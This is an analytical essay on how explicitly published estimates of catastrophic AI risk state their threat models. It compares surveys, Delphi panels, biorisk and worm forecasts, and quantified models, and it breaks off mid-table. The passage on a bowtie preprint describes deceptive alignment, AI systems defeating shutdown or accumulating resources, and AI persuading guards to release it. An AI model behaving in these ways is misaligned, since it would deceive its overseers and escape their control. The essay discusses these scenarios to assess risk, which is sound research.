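# Explicit and tacit threat models in assessing catastrophic risk from advanced AI

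## What a threat model is and when it counts as explicit

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Anyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI reasons from some threat model, if only a vague one, because it is hard to judge how likely an event is without some idea of how it would happen. "Catastrophe" is a loose term. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) use it for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and they include human extinction.

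A threat model is explicit when another person can apply it using only what is written, without asking its author. It is tacit to the extent that its author relies on it without having written it down. A model can easily be partly explicit and partly tacit. Some analysts write down their threat model and share it, while others publish only a number and leave the reasoning behind it unwritten.

Security specialists usually reserve the term "threat model" for cases with an adversary who means to do harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, follow that usage, though they note that other sources, including the US standards body NIST, also count unintended threats. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also uses the narrower sense, since its threat scenarios describe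 "how different actors might use a frontier AI model to realize a catastrophic outcome". The wider sense suits AI better because one of the main dangers in dispute is that an AI system escapes its operators' control, which could happen without a human attacker.

### One scenario, with and without numbers

Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for modelling AI risk, sketch a misuse scenario about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords. With a few details filled in, it has four steps:

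1. A developer releases an AI model that can write highly convincing phishing messages, without sufficient safeguards.
2. A criminal group adapts the model to attack electricity companies.
3. The companies' defences miss the messages, and employees hand over passwords.
4. The group uses the passwords to reach the systems that run the grid, and causes a widespread blackout.

This is a threat model. It becomes a risk model when someone adds quantities to it so that it gives a probability or an expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that step 1 has an 80% chance of happening within a year, and that the later steps have chances of 50%, 20% and 5%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the four gives a 0.4% chance that all the steps happen.

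The steps and the links between them are the model's structure, and each of the four quantities is a parameter. An analyst who thinks defences are worse, and raises the 20% to 40%, has changed a parameter and doubled the answer. A colleague who says the criminals could buy stolen passwords instead is objecting to the structure, and adjusting the four numbers does not really address that objection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that modellers choose the structure before they estimate any parameter, and find the choice difficult to revisit afterwards.

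The phrase "on the assumption that the steps before it have happened" matters because the success of one step can change the probability of the next. Suppose the released model is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. With a strong model, step 3 succeeds 35% of the time and step 4 succeeds 9% of the time; with a weak one, the figures are 5% and 1%. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the two steps now tend to succeed together, so the chance of both is 1.6% rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying the averages. The risk of a blackout rises from 0.4% to 0.64%. An expert who gave 5% for step 4 forgot to assume that step 3 had already succeeded. Under that assumption, the probability is 8% (1.6% divided by 20%).

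Jackson and colleagues think this sort of dependence is common, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Most current risk models nonetheless treat their parameters as independent. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be dependent, and a model with ten parameters has forty-five, which is one reason to keep a model small.

### How analysts draw a model and fill it in

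Event trees and fault trees are standard ways for engineers to draw a structure. The phishing scenario is a simple event tree, which starts from an initiating event (the release) and branches forward at each point where a defence holds or fails. A fault tree would start from the blackout and work back to its causes, joining them with AND where the failure needs all of them and with OR where any one is enough. The stolen-password objection would enter as an OR. Both methods had their first large-scale use in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Koessler and Schuett suspect that these methods alone may be too simple for catastrophic AI risk, where economic and political factors interact with technical ones.

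A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. In the example, a single variable for the strength of the AI model would feed into both step 3 and step 4, so evidence of a strong model would raise the probability of both.

Estimating the numbers is a separate problem. When there are few records to draw on, modellers use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts. A Delphi study is an elicitation done in rounds. The experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's estimates and reasons, and then revise their answers.

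### Four grades of explicitness

An analyst who believes in the phishing scenario can publish more or less of it. The figures in the table are again invented.

| Grade | What the analyst publishes about the same scenario |
|---|---|
| A bare number | "The risk from AI-assisted hacking is 0.4%." |
| A defined outcome with no stated path | "There is a 0.4% chance that, within twelve months, attackers using an AI model cut off power to ten million people for at least a day." |
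| A written path without fixed parameters | The four steps in order, perhaps with 0.4% as an overall judgement, but no defined quantity for each step. |
| A fixed structure with defined parameters and recorded reasons | The four steps and the rule for combining them, with an entry for each. For step 3: "The chance, given step 2, that at least one targeted company loses a working password and notices nothing for 24 hours. 20%, because two of ten comparable test attacks went unnoticed." |

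A reader can do almost nothing with the number alone, not even disagree properly, since the author may have had a smaller blackout or a longer period in mind. Defining the outcome fixes that, but it makes only the question explicit, not the threat model. A much-used survey question, for example, asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two people may both answer 10% while one is thinking of an AI system that seizes control and the other of terrorists with an engineered virus. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put this question to 241 AI language models and also had each pick the most likely cause from a list of four. Each choice gives a label for the path to the outcome but none of the steps along it.

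A written path lets readers look for missing steps and argue about the order, but they still have to supply many details themselves, such as what counts as "sufficient safeguards" and at how many companies the defences have to fail. Adding numbers doesn't necessarily help. Two experts can both enter 20% in a spreadsheet for "defences fail" and mean different things by it if nobody has written down whose defences, or over what period.

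A model fully meets the test of use without the author only if it has a fixed structure, defined parameters and recorded reasons. Without the reasons, another analyst can copy the 20% but cannot tell when it is out of date. Jackson and colleagues report a proposal for a running log of the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence and level of confidence for each, so that whoever maintains the model can see which assumptions a new AI system or a new kind of attack has undermined.

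### Why an analyst may be unable to write the model down

An analyst who publishes only a number may sometimes be lazy or secretive, but may also be unable to explain what the number is based on. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave reasons to expect that people often can't set out what they rely on, however willing they are. *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) says that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, knows how to keep her balance but may have no idea, or an entirely wrong one, of how she does it.

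Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. When we attend to a whole, such as a familiar face, we rely on many particulars that we are not attending to. We can describe the whole, but we know the particulars mainly through what they contribute to it. He applies this to medical diagnosis, which is closer to an analyst's work than cycling is. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student cannot use the list until she has learned from seeing patients what the symptoms look like. He also cites experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. An analyst in the same position would, in good faith, write down a different threat model from the one behind her risk estimate.

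*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) provides some direct evidence from surgery. Researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck, and compared what they said with a full list of steps compiled with the help of three other surgeons. The teachers left out, on average, 71% of the points of clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In separate interviews, they described 44% of all the steps from free recall, and 66% when prompted with structured questions. The study was small, with three surgeons and one procedure, but the omissions were large and the surgeons had no reason to hide anything.

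Polanyi allowed for this kind of partial success. He accepted that studying the elements of a skill one by one can turn some tacit knowledge into explicit inference. But he denied that the process could be completed, because any written statement still needs a reader who understands how it bears on experience. Even the most explicit risk model therefore depends on its user's judgement, for example to recognise a "comparable test attack".

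The analogy with risk analysts is limited because no analyst has had a judgment about AI catastrophes corrected by its outcome, whereas a cyclist who makes a mistake falls off and a surgeon sees what happens to the patient. Having a tacit threat model is therefore not evidence that an analyst has the kind of knowledge Polanyi described. The model could as easily be an untested habit.

### Reproducibility and accuracy

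A written model might offer reproducibility, meaning that a repeated estimate comes out much the same. The word covers several tests. Same-panel reproducibility means that the same experts reach similar numbers when they repeat an estimate, for example by filling in the phishing model again three months later. New-panel reproducibility means that other experts reach similar numbers when they fill in the same model. New-builder reproducibility means that another team reaches similar numbers when it is given only the question about the blackout and builds its own model.

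A panel may repeat its answers because its members remember them or have fixed opinions, so its consistency doesn't show that a new panel would agree. If a new panel, whose members have no earlier answers to remember, does agree, that is better evidence that the written definitions guide the judgments. Nobody can run this test on a tacit model, because there is nothing to give the new panel. Testing the model's structure requires a new team to build its own model. Jackson and colleagues observe that even comparing the two models is difficult if one team has drawn a fault tree and the other a Bayesian network. They suggest that agreement on the ranking of possible countermeasures may be useful even if the two teams' totals differ widely.

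Estimates can be reproducible without being accurate, because they can agree with each other and still be wrong about the world. If the phishing model leaves out stolen passwords, every panel that uses it faithfully will leave them out too, and all of their estimates will be too low.

Kauk's language models are an extreme case of agreement that proves little. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The corresponding range among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question was 0% to 70%. Kauk doubts that the models are making independent judgements, because they probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, researchers or forecasters. Each model's answers also varied when Kauk repeated the question. Only about half of the variation in single answers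 came from lasting differences between the models and their settings, and the rest was noise from one run to the next.

In other fields, people can check models against events, as when actuaries compare a model of flood risk with flood records. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, makes the related point that subjective estimates are especially hard to calibrate for risks such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), which lack historical rates. Parts of a model are easier to test. Researchers can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a set task, and compare the result with the parameter for that step. Such a trial could correct the 20% in the phishing model, but it would not reveal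 a route to the blackout that the model omits.

People who assess AI risk disagree about what writing down a threat model achieves, since nobody can settle the matter by scoring forecasts of catastrophe. Some think written models make expert judgement reproducible and teachable. Others think written models can hide disagreement, because experts may accept the same steps but understand the concepts in them differently. A third group thinks analysts' judgement serves just as well whether or not anyone has written down the model behind it.

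## Which published estimates rest on written models

Most published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI come from surveys in which researchers defined an outcome and left each respondent to supply the threat model. Far fewer come from written models with a number for each step, and at least one of those models uses some numbers from the surveys.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) attempted this kind of sorting earlier, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They reviewed 66 sources on the probability of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a disaster associated with these, with causes ranging from asteroids to pandemics. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the figure relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

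They grouped the figures by method and rated each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and its usefulness for policy. One person's opinion scored low to medium on rigour, an averaged survey of experts scored medium, and a Delphi study or similar structured elicitation scored medium to high.

Sorting by explicitness gives a different order. A Delphi panel can exchange reasons for several rounds without anyone writing down a path to the harm that the whole panel accepts, while one person working alone can write down every step. Beard and colleagues noticed that people rarely set out their reasoning, even where doing so would have taken almost no effort. They attribute this mainly to concern for reputation, since others may decide that clearly stated reasoning is mistaken.

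### Figures from individuals

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* has the fuller quotation. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. Both spoke in interviews described in SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,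 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Hubinger and Hinton at least define a clear outcome, extinction within ten years. Irving's 50% estimate, as reported, has no time period. He may be five times as pessimistic as Hubinger, or he may be considering a much longer period, such as the next two centuries.

Hinton also mentioned ways it could happen, including engineered viruses, cyberattacks and an AI system that causes chaos just by talking to people, and said there were "countless other ways". These are labels for paths, like the four causes that Kauk offered to language models. Someone who doubts that a virus could kill everyone cannot work out how much to subtract from Hinton's 10%.

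### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The main question on extreme risk, which Kauk later put to language models, is about extinction or severe disempowerment. It defines the outcome loosely and doesn't specify a deadline or a cause.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 answered the main extinction question. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

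AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about one in ten. They kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only about two points, to 18.3%.

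The median's doubling from 5% to 10% could have come from a small share of respondents changing their minds, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Across three wordings of the question in the latest edition, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If a couple of respondents in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have stayed below 10%.

Wording affects answers much more on some subjects than on others. The average over all three versions of the extinction question was 18.2%, compared with 18.3% for the main version alone. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 edition, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%.

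Questions about timing produced a far larger gap. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. One would expect the second milestone to follow the first fairly closely. The survey team say the reason for the 56-year gap isn't clear, although differences in the definitions and the form of the questions may be part of it. AI Impacts described the same split in 2023 as something that always happens.

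The two dates should fit together much better if respondents worked from a settled account of how automation would unfold. The gap suggests that many of them form an answer when they read the question, based on whatever its wording brings to mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a similar criticism of the extinction question.

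The choice of respondents can matter even more. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. This pessimism is unsurprising, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. The AI Impacts survey may have a milder bias in the opposite direction, because it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. Those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names.

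The survey gives some clues to the threats respondents have in mind, but it doesn't show which threats their extinction estimates rest on. According to Portfolio, roughly 70% were substantially or extremely concerned that dangerous groups would obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses in the next thirty years, and 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. A respondent might worry most about engineered viruses because they seem more likely to her, yet base her entire 10% estimate on an AI takeover because she thinks a virus would leave survivors who could rebuild.

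### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Delphi study

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, had specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) try to persuade one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites a figure from it of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. A single figure can hide a wide gap between the two groups, since specialists in long-range forecasting exercises often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The tournament question improves on the AI Impacts one by setting a deadline and dropping "disempowerment", which respondents could interpret broadly, but it still leaves each forecaster to decide how AI might cause extinction.

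The same is true of the Delphi study itself, although it is much more detailed. Between September and November 2025, the researchers took 272 experts through three rounds of questions on 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts answered only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 respondents. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to estimate how severe the harm would be over the next five years.

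A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming that governments and companies took no new AI-specific measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. The two highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

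The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. In piloting, the researchers found that this was too low, because some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year, which left little to forecast. They also noted that other work on global catastrophes tends to use thresholds of $100 billion or more. They raised the threshold but left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to no category.

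Deaths, financial losses or intangible damage can each qualify an event for the same label, so two experts can agree on a probability of 20% while expecting different events. One may be thinking of a million deaths from a weapon and the other of a costly series of hacks. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different causal paths to the threshold. They also doubt that the thresholds are equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

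The categories are also broad. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious users, from AI systems with the wrong goals, and from malfunctions, which most people would treat as three separate threat models. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from national autonomous weapons programmes to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. The researchers accepted this because finer categories would have been too much work for a panel that already had 24 risks to rate.

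For a second set of estimates, experts assumed that governments and companies would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps against the risks. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The researchers kept the description of those steps short because a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored respondents on a number with no clear practical meaning. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. For example, two experts could both have answered 12% when one assumed strict licensing of AI models and the other assumed voluntary testing.

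This study does well to publish all its data and to quote from the experts' reasons in its supplementary files. But a published reason is not necessarily a step in a model. One expert explained the persistence of cyber risk by calling cyberattacks from states and others "a permanent fixture". That may well be right, but it does little to explain why the chance of catastrophe should be 12% rather than 2%.

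### Two studies with part of the path written down

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* specifies both a starting point and an outcome. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI language models were assumed to have several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is an estimate of the uplift, the extra risk from AI assistance.

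The experts then considered safeguards on the language models combined with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Their median estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline.

Respondents had the capabilities, the countermeasures and the number of deaths in writing, but had to fill in most of what connects them. A respondent who raises an estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% must have some view of who would attempt an attack, which pathogen they would choose, how much a troubleshooting assistant would help with the other stages of the work, and how far the disease would spread before health authorities contained it.

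Because the assumptions were partly written down, the researchers could check one of them. One of the stated capabilities was a score on a test, so they ran the test and found that language models had already reached the virologists' level, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. This does not show that the current annual risk is 1.5%, because the experts had assumed several capabilities and the test measured only one.

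In 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which sets out more of the intermediate steps in its threat model. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The study concerns worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. The researchers identify one main bottleneck to building such a worm, an "elite exploit". This is an attack on widely used software that spreads without user action and lets the attacker run code on the victim's machine with high privileges.

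Their model divides the risk into the capability of attackers, their willingness to release a worm, and the damage that follows. They drew on historical cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. They conclude that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, the extra damage from worms could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. When respondents assumed that the capability was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median for total expected damage in a year increased by a factor of two to five.

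Because this path is written down, sceptics can dispute specific claims in it. They could argue that elite exploits aren't the bottleneck, or that most moderately skilled attackers want ransom payments and would gain nothing from wrecking data. The path is less explicit about what happens after the exploit exists. A respondent who estimates the chance of a $10 billion attack still has to judge how many attackers would release a worm and how fast companies would repair the flaw. The researchers attach high uncertainty to every estimate because the sample was small and the evidence patchy.

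### A model with a number for every step

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI belongs in the most explicit group, because it breaks the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into a chain of premises and gives each a probability. SaferAI's approach to misuse scenarios also belongs in this group, although it is a method for building risk models rather than a single estimate.

A newer example, a preprint from June 2026, uses a bowtie diagram to model the loss of human control over advanced AI. A bowtie diagram puts the unwanted event in the centre, with a fault tree of its possible causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left may stop a cause from leading to the event, and barriers on the right may limit the damage.

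The modellers chose six threats, including an AI system that improves itself without limit, one that accumulates resources, and one that defeats attempts to shut it down. They gave each threat a probability of arising by 2070 and each barrier a probability of failing. They gave deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only until it can safely stop, a 20% chance of arising. Such a system must then get past training that makes it accept correction (60% chance of failing), monitoring of its inner workings (50%), and alignment techniques meant to keep working as systems grow more capable (45%). Multiplying the four numbers gives a 2.7% chance that the threat arises and gets past all three barriers.

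Adding up the six paths in the same way gives 12.4%. The modellers also gave each input a range and ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges 1,000 times. The median result was a 12.8% chance of losing control by 2070, and 90% of the results lay between 11.3% and 14.4%. Anyone can reproduce the 12.4% figure from the published table with a calculator, which isn't possible for any of the survey results above.

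The narrow range is misleading, however, because the simulation draws each input independently, so high values for some barriers largely offset low values for others. But a modeller who is too optimistic about monitoring is probably too optimistic about shutdown switches as well. The total is about 4% with every input at the bottom of its published range and about 30% with every input at the top.

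Treating the barriers as independent also lowers the central figure, as it did in the phishing example. In the extreme case, where any system that beats the strongest barrier on a path also beats the rest, the six paths add up to about 38%. The modellers list independence among their assumptions and warn that correlated failures could raise the risk, but neither the 12.8% nor the range around it includes this effect.

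The weakest part of the model is the source of its inputs, which are all expert judgements or the modellers' own readings of them. In the table's notes, the modellers acknowledge that the connection between an input and its source can be loose. For example, the 60% chance that containment fails relies on role-playing experiments in which a person acting as an AI often persuaded a human guard to release it. The modellers note that no source gives that range. For the threat of power-seeking, they start from AI Impacts' 5% median for extinction and say, without showing how, that this implies a probability of about 18%. They later observe that their result agrees with expert surveys, but because survey figures went into the model, this agreement is less informative than disagreement would have been.

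The published table also reveals a clear error that readers could not have found from the headline figures alone. The modellers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, describe it as the severity if control is lost, and take it as a sign that the barriers on the right work well in most scenarios. But under their formula, the 1.85 already includes the roughly 13% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the published values add up to about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds the severities of consequences that can occur together. The 1.85 therefore doesn't support their conclusion about the barriers.

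### The estimates side by side

The table uses the four grades of explicitness introduced earlier. Two of the studies fall between grades.

| Estimate | Date | Outcome as defined | Headline figure | Grade | Answers and reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | 2026 | Human extinction, no period stated | About 50% | Bare number | His figure |
| Hinton and Hubinger | 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | 10%; more than 10% | Defined outcome | Their figures; Hinton lists some causes |
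| AI Impacts survey | Collected 2024, published 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Defined outcome | Distribution of answers; the question asks for no reasons |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2023 | Human extinction from AI this century | Roughly 3% | Defined outcome | Group figures |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Collected 2025, published 2026 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a civilisational equivalent, within five years | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks | Defined outcome | Open data and quoted reasons |
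| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, per year | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with stated AI capabilities | Defined outcome with part of a path | Group medians |
| *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* | 2026 | At least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 | Probability roughly triples with the capability | Written path with some parameters | Group medians and the reasoning behind the model |
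| Carlsmith's report | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | More than 10%, in a later revision | Fixed structure with parameters | One author's figures and reasons |
| Bowtie preprint | 2026 | Loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070 | 12.8% | Fixed structure with parameters | Every input, with a note on its origin |

Both fully written models in the table concern loss of control, which is perhaps surprising because it is the risk with the least direct evidence. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, researchers have written down parts of the path, which others can begin to test. For the slower social risks, the estimates here are only overall probabilities, with no shared account of the steps leading to catastrophe. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe at 18.0% from the concentration of power in a few hands and 16.6% from reckless competition between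 AI developers or states. Either figure would rank among the highest in the table.

Several of the figures are close to 10%, but this doesn't show agreement, because they are probabilities of different outcomes over different periods. The bowtie's 12.8% is the chance of losing control by 2070, whether or not anyone dies as a result. AI Impacts' 10% is the chance of extinction or something nearly as bad, with no time limit. Hinton's 10% is the chance that everyone will be dead within a decade, which makes it far more pessimistic than the other two.

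The two figures are hard to compare even over a common period, because they cover different events. The biologists' risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years if it stays constant, which is a third of the Delphi panel's five-year figure of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. But the biologists considered only epidemics, with a threshold of 100,000 deaths. The Delphi panel's threshold was ten times as many deaths, or $100 billion in losses from hacking. Nobody recorded how much of the 21% was for epidemics.

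Whether a worm attack counts can depend heavily on the threshold. One that cost $50 billion would easily count in the GovAI study. It would also have been a catastrophe under the Delphi researchers' pilot definition, but under the final one it falls in the gap in the scale. For comparison, the Persuasion Tournament reserved "catastrophe" for events with around 800 million deaths. Forecasters in that tournament and a related one gave such events a probability of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi researchers attribute the difference between those figures and their own to their more lenient definition. That surely explains part of it, but their experts may also be more worried, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

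A model's total is also hard to compare with a survey's median, even when both concern the same outcome. Beard and colleagues point out that the median answers to the parts of a question need not combine into the median answer to the whole. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI system, and then the chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. The first says 10% and 90%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 90% and 10%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. A modeller who takes the median for each step gets 50% and 50%, and so a total of 25%, almost three times as high from the same opinions.

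Two figures are not usefully comparable just because they come from the same written model. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Both sides estimated the chance of a global pandemic by multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that biosecurity then fails, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

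## The case for written, shared models

Suppose two analysts each give a 6% chance that someone will use AI to cause an epidemic in the next ten years. The first sees a 60% chance that a company will release an AI model able to guide a user through making a dangerous virus, and a 10% chance that someone would then use it to cause an epidemic. The second sees a 10% chance of such a release, and a 60% chance that someone would then use the model to cause an epidemic. Both pairs of estimates multiply to 6%, so a survey that asked only for the overall probability would record the analysts as agreeing.

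They would stop agreeing as soon as a company released such a model, because the first analyst should then move to 10% and the second to 60%. If instead a large trial convinced both that the chance of an epidemic after a release was only 5%, the first analyst's total would halve to 3%, while the second's would fall to 0.5%.

Advocates of written models want analysts to publish the two factors as well as the 6%. Others can then see where experts disagree, which step contributes most to the risk, and what to revise in light of new evidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) publish specific figures that they expect to be wrong, so that experts can identify the ones they dispute and work together to improve them.

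The advocates also want estimates that can be proved wrong. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is very hard to refute. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses don't change, its builders have a clear reason to review it. Numbers also make it possible to set limits. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could enforce a similar rule for AI without estimating the risk in comparable units.

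### SaferAI's six steps

Both papers come from SaferAI, which has applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method begins with choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, target and attack. Even short lists of the three give 560 combinations. SaferAI favoured attacks that have been common, and dropped those that seemed unrealistic, that nearly duplicated others, or in which AI would make little difference. One of the nine it kept is a ransomware attack in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

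The second step is to split the scenario into parameters. There are four main ones: the number of groups (N), the attempts each group makes in a year (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage from each success (D). The expected annual loss is their product:

Expected annual loss = N × A × P × D

The chance of success has its own structure, for which SaferAI uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. SaferAI generally includes a tactic only if failure at it would end the attack. Because an attacker must succeed at all the remaining steps, their probabilities multiply:

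P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

As in the phishing model, each probability assumes success at the steps before it. But when an attacker can try several routes to the same end, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail. Two independent routes with a 30% chance each give 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

In the third step, SaferAI estimates the baseline, meaning the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. It draws on crime statistics, case reports and industry surveys, and has a cybersecurity expert review each model. The ransomware model has nine uncertain steps, including a 60% chance of getting into the network and a 50% chance of running malicious software there. Together they give a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. With the modellers' most likely values for the other parameters, the loss is:

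10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that bear on the parameters. SaferAI uses benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run on every new AI model. It picked two from more than twenty. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to manipulate people, so the estimators have to extrapolate from a different skill for steps that depend on manipulation.

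In the fifth step, SaferAI estimates the uplift from AI. It ranks the benchmark tasks by difficulty and selects about five. For each task, it asks experts what value a parameter would take if criminals had full use of an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The answers form a curve relating benchmark performance to the parameter's value. When a developer releases a better AI model, anyone can test it, read new values off the curves and recalculate the loss without reconvening the experts. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for the ransomware model, and AI language models acting as experts supplied them for the other eight.

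Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain test score raises the chance of running malicious software from 50% to 75%, and the number of attempts from 200 to 300. Each change multiplies the loss by 1.5, so together they raise it from $102 million to $230 million a year. The uplift is the difference, $128 million a year.

The last step is to combine the experts' estimates. Experts give a best guess and a range for each parameter, and a simulation like the bowtie model's turns those ranges into a spread of possible losses. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together instead of being offset by an optimist's low ones.

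### What a reader can check in the ransomware model

The $102 million is only a rough check on the baseline, and SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet. But Murray and colleagues publish their inputs and the reasons for them, so readers can work out which inputs matter most. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from its most likely value to the low and high ends of the modellers' range.

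| Input | Low | Most likely | High | Annual loss at low and high ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | $10 million to $410 million |
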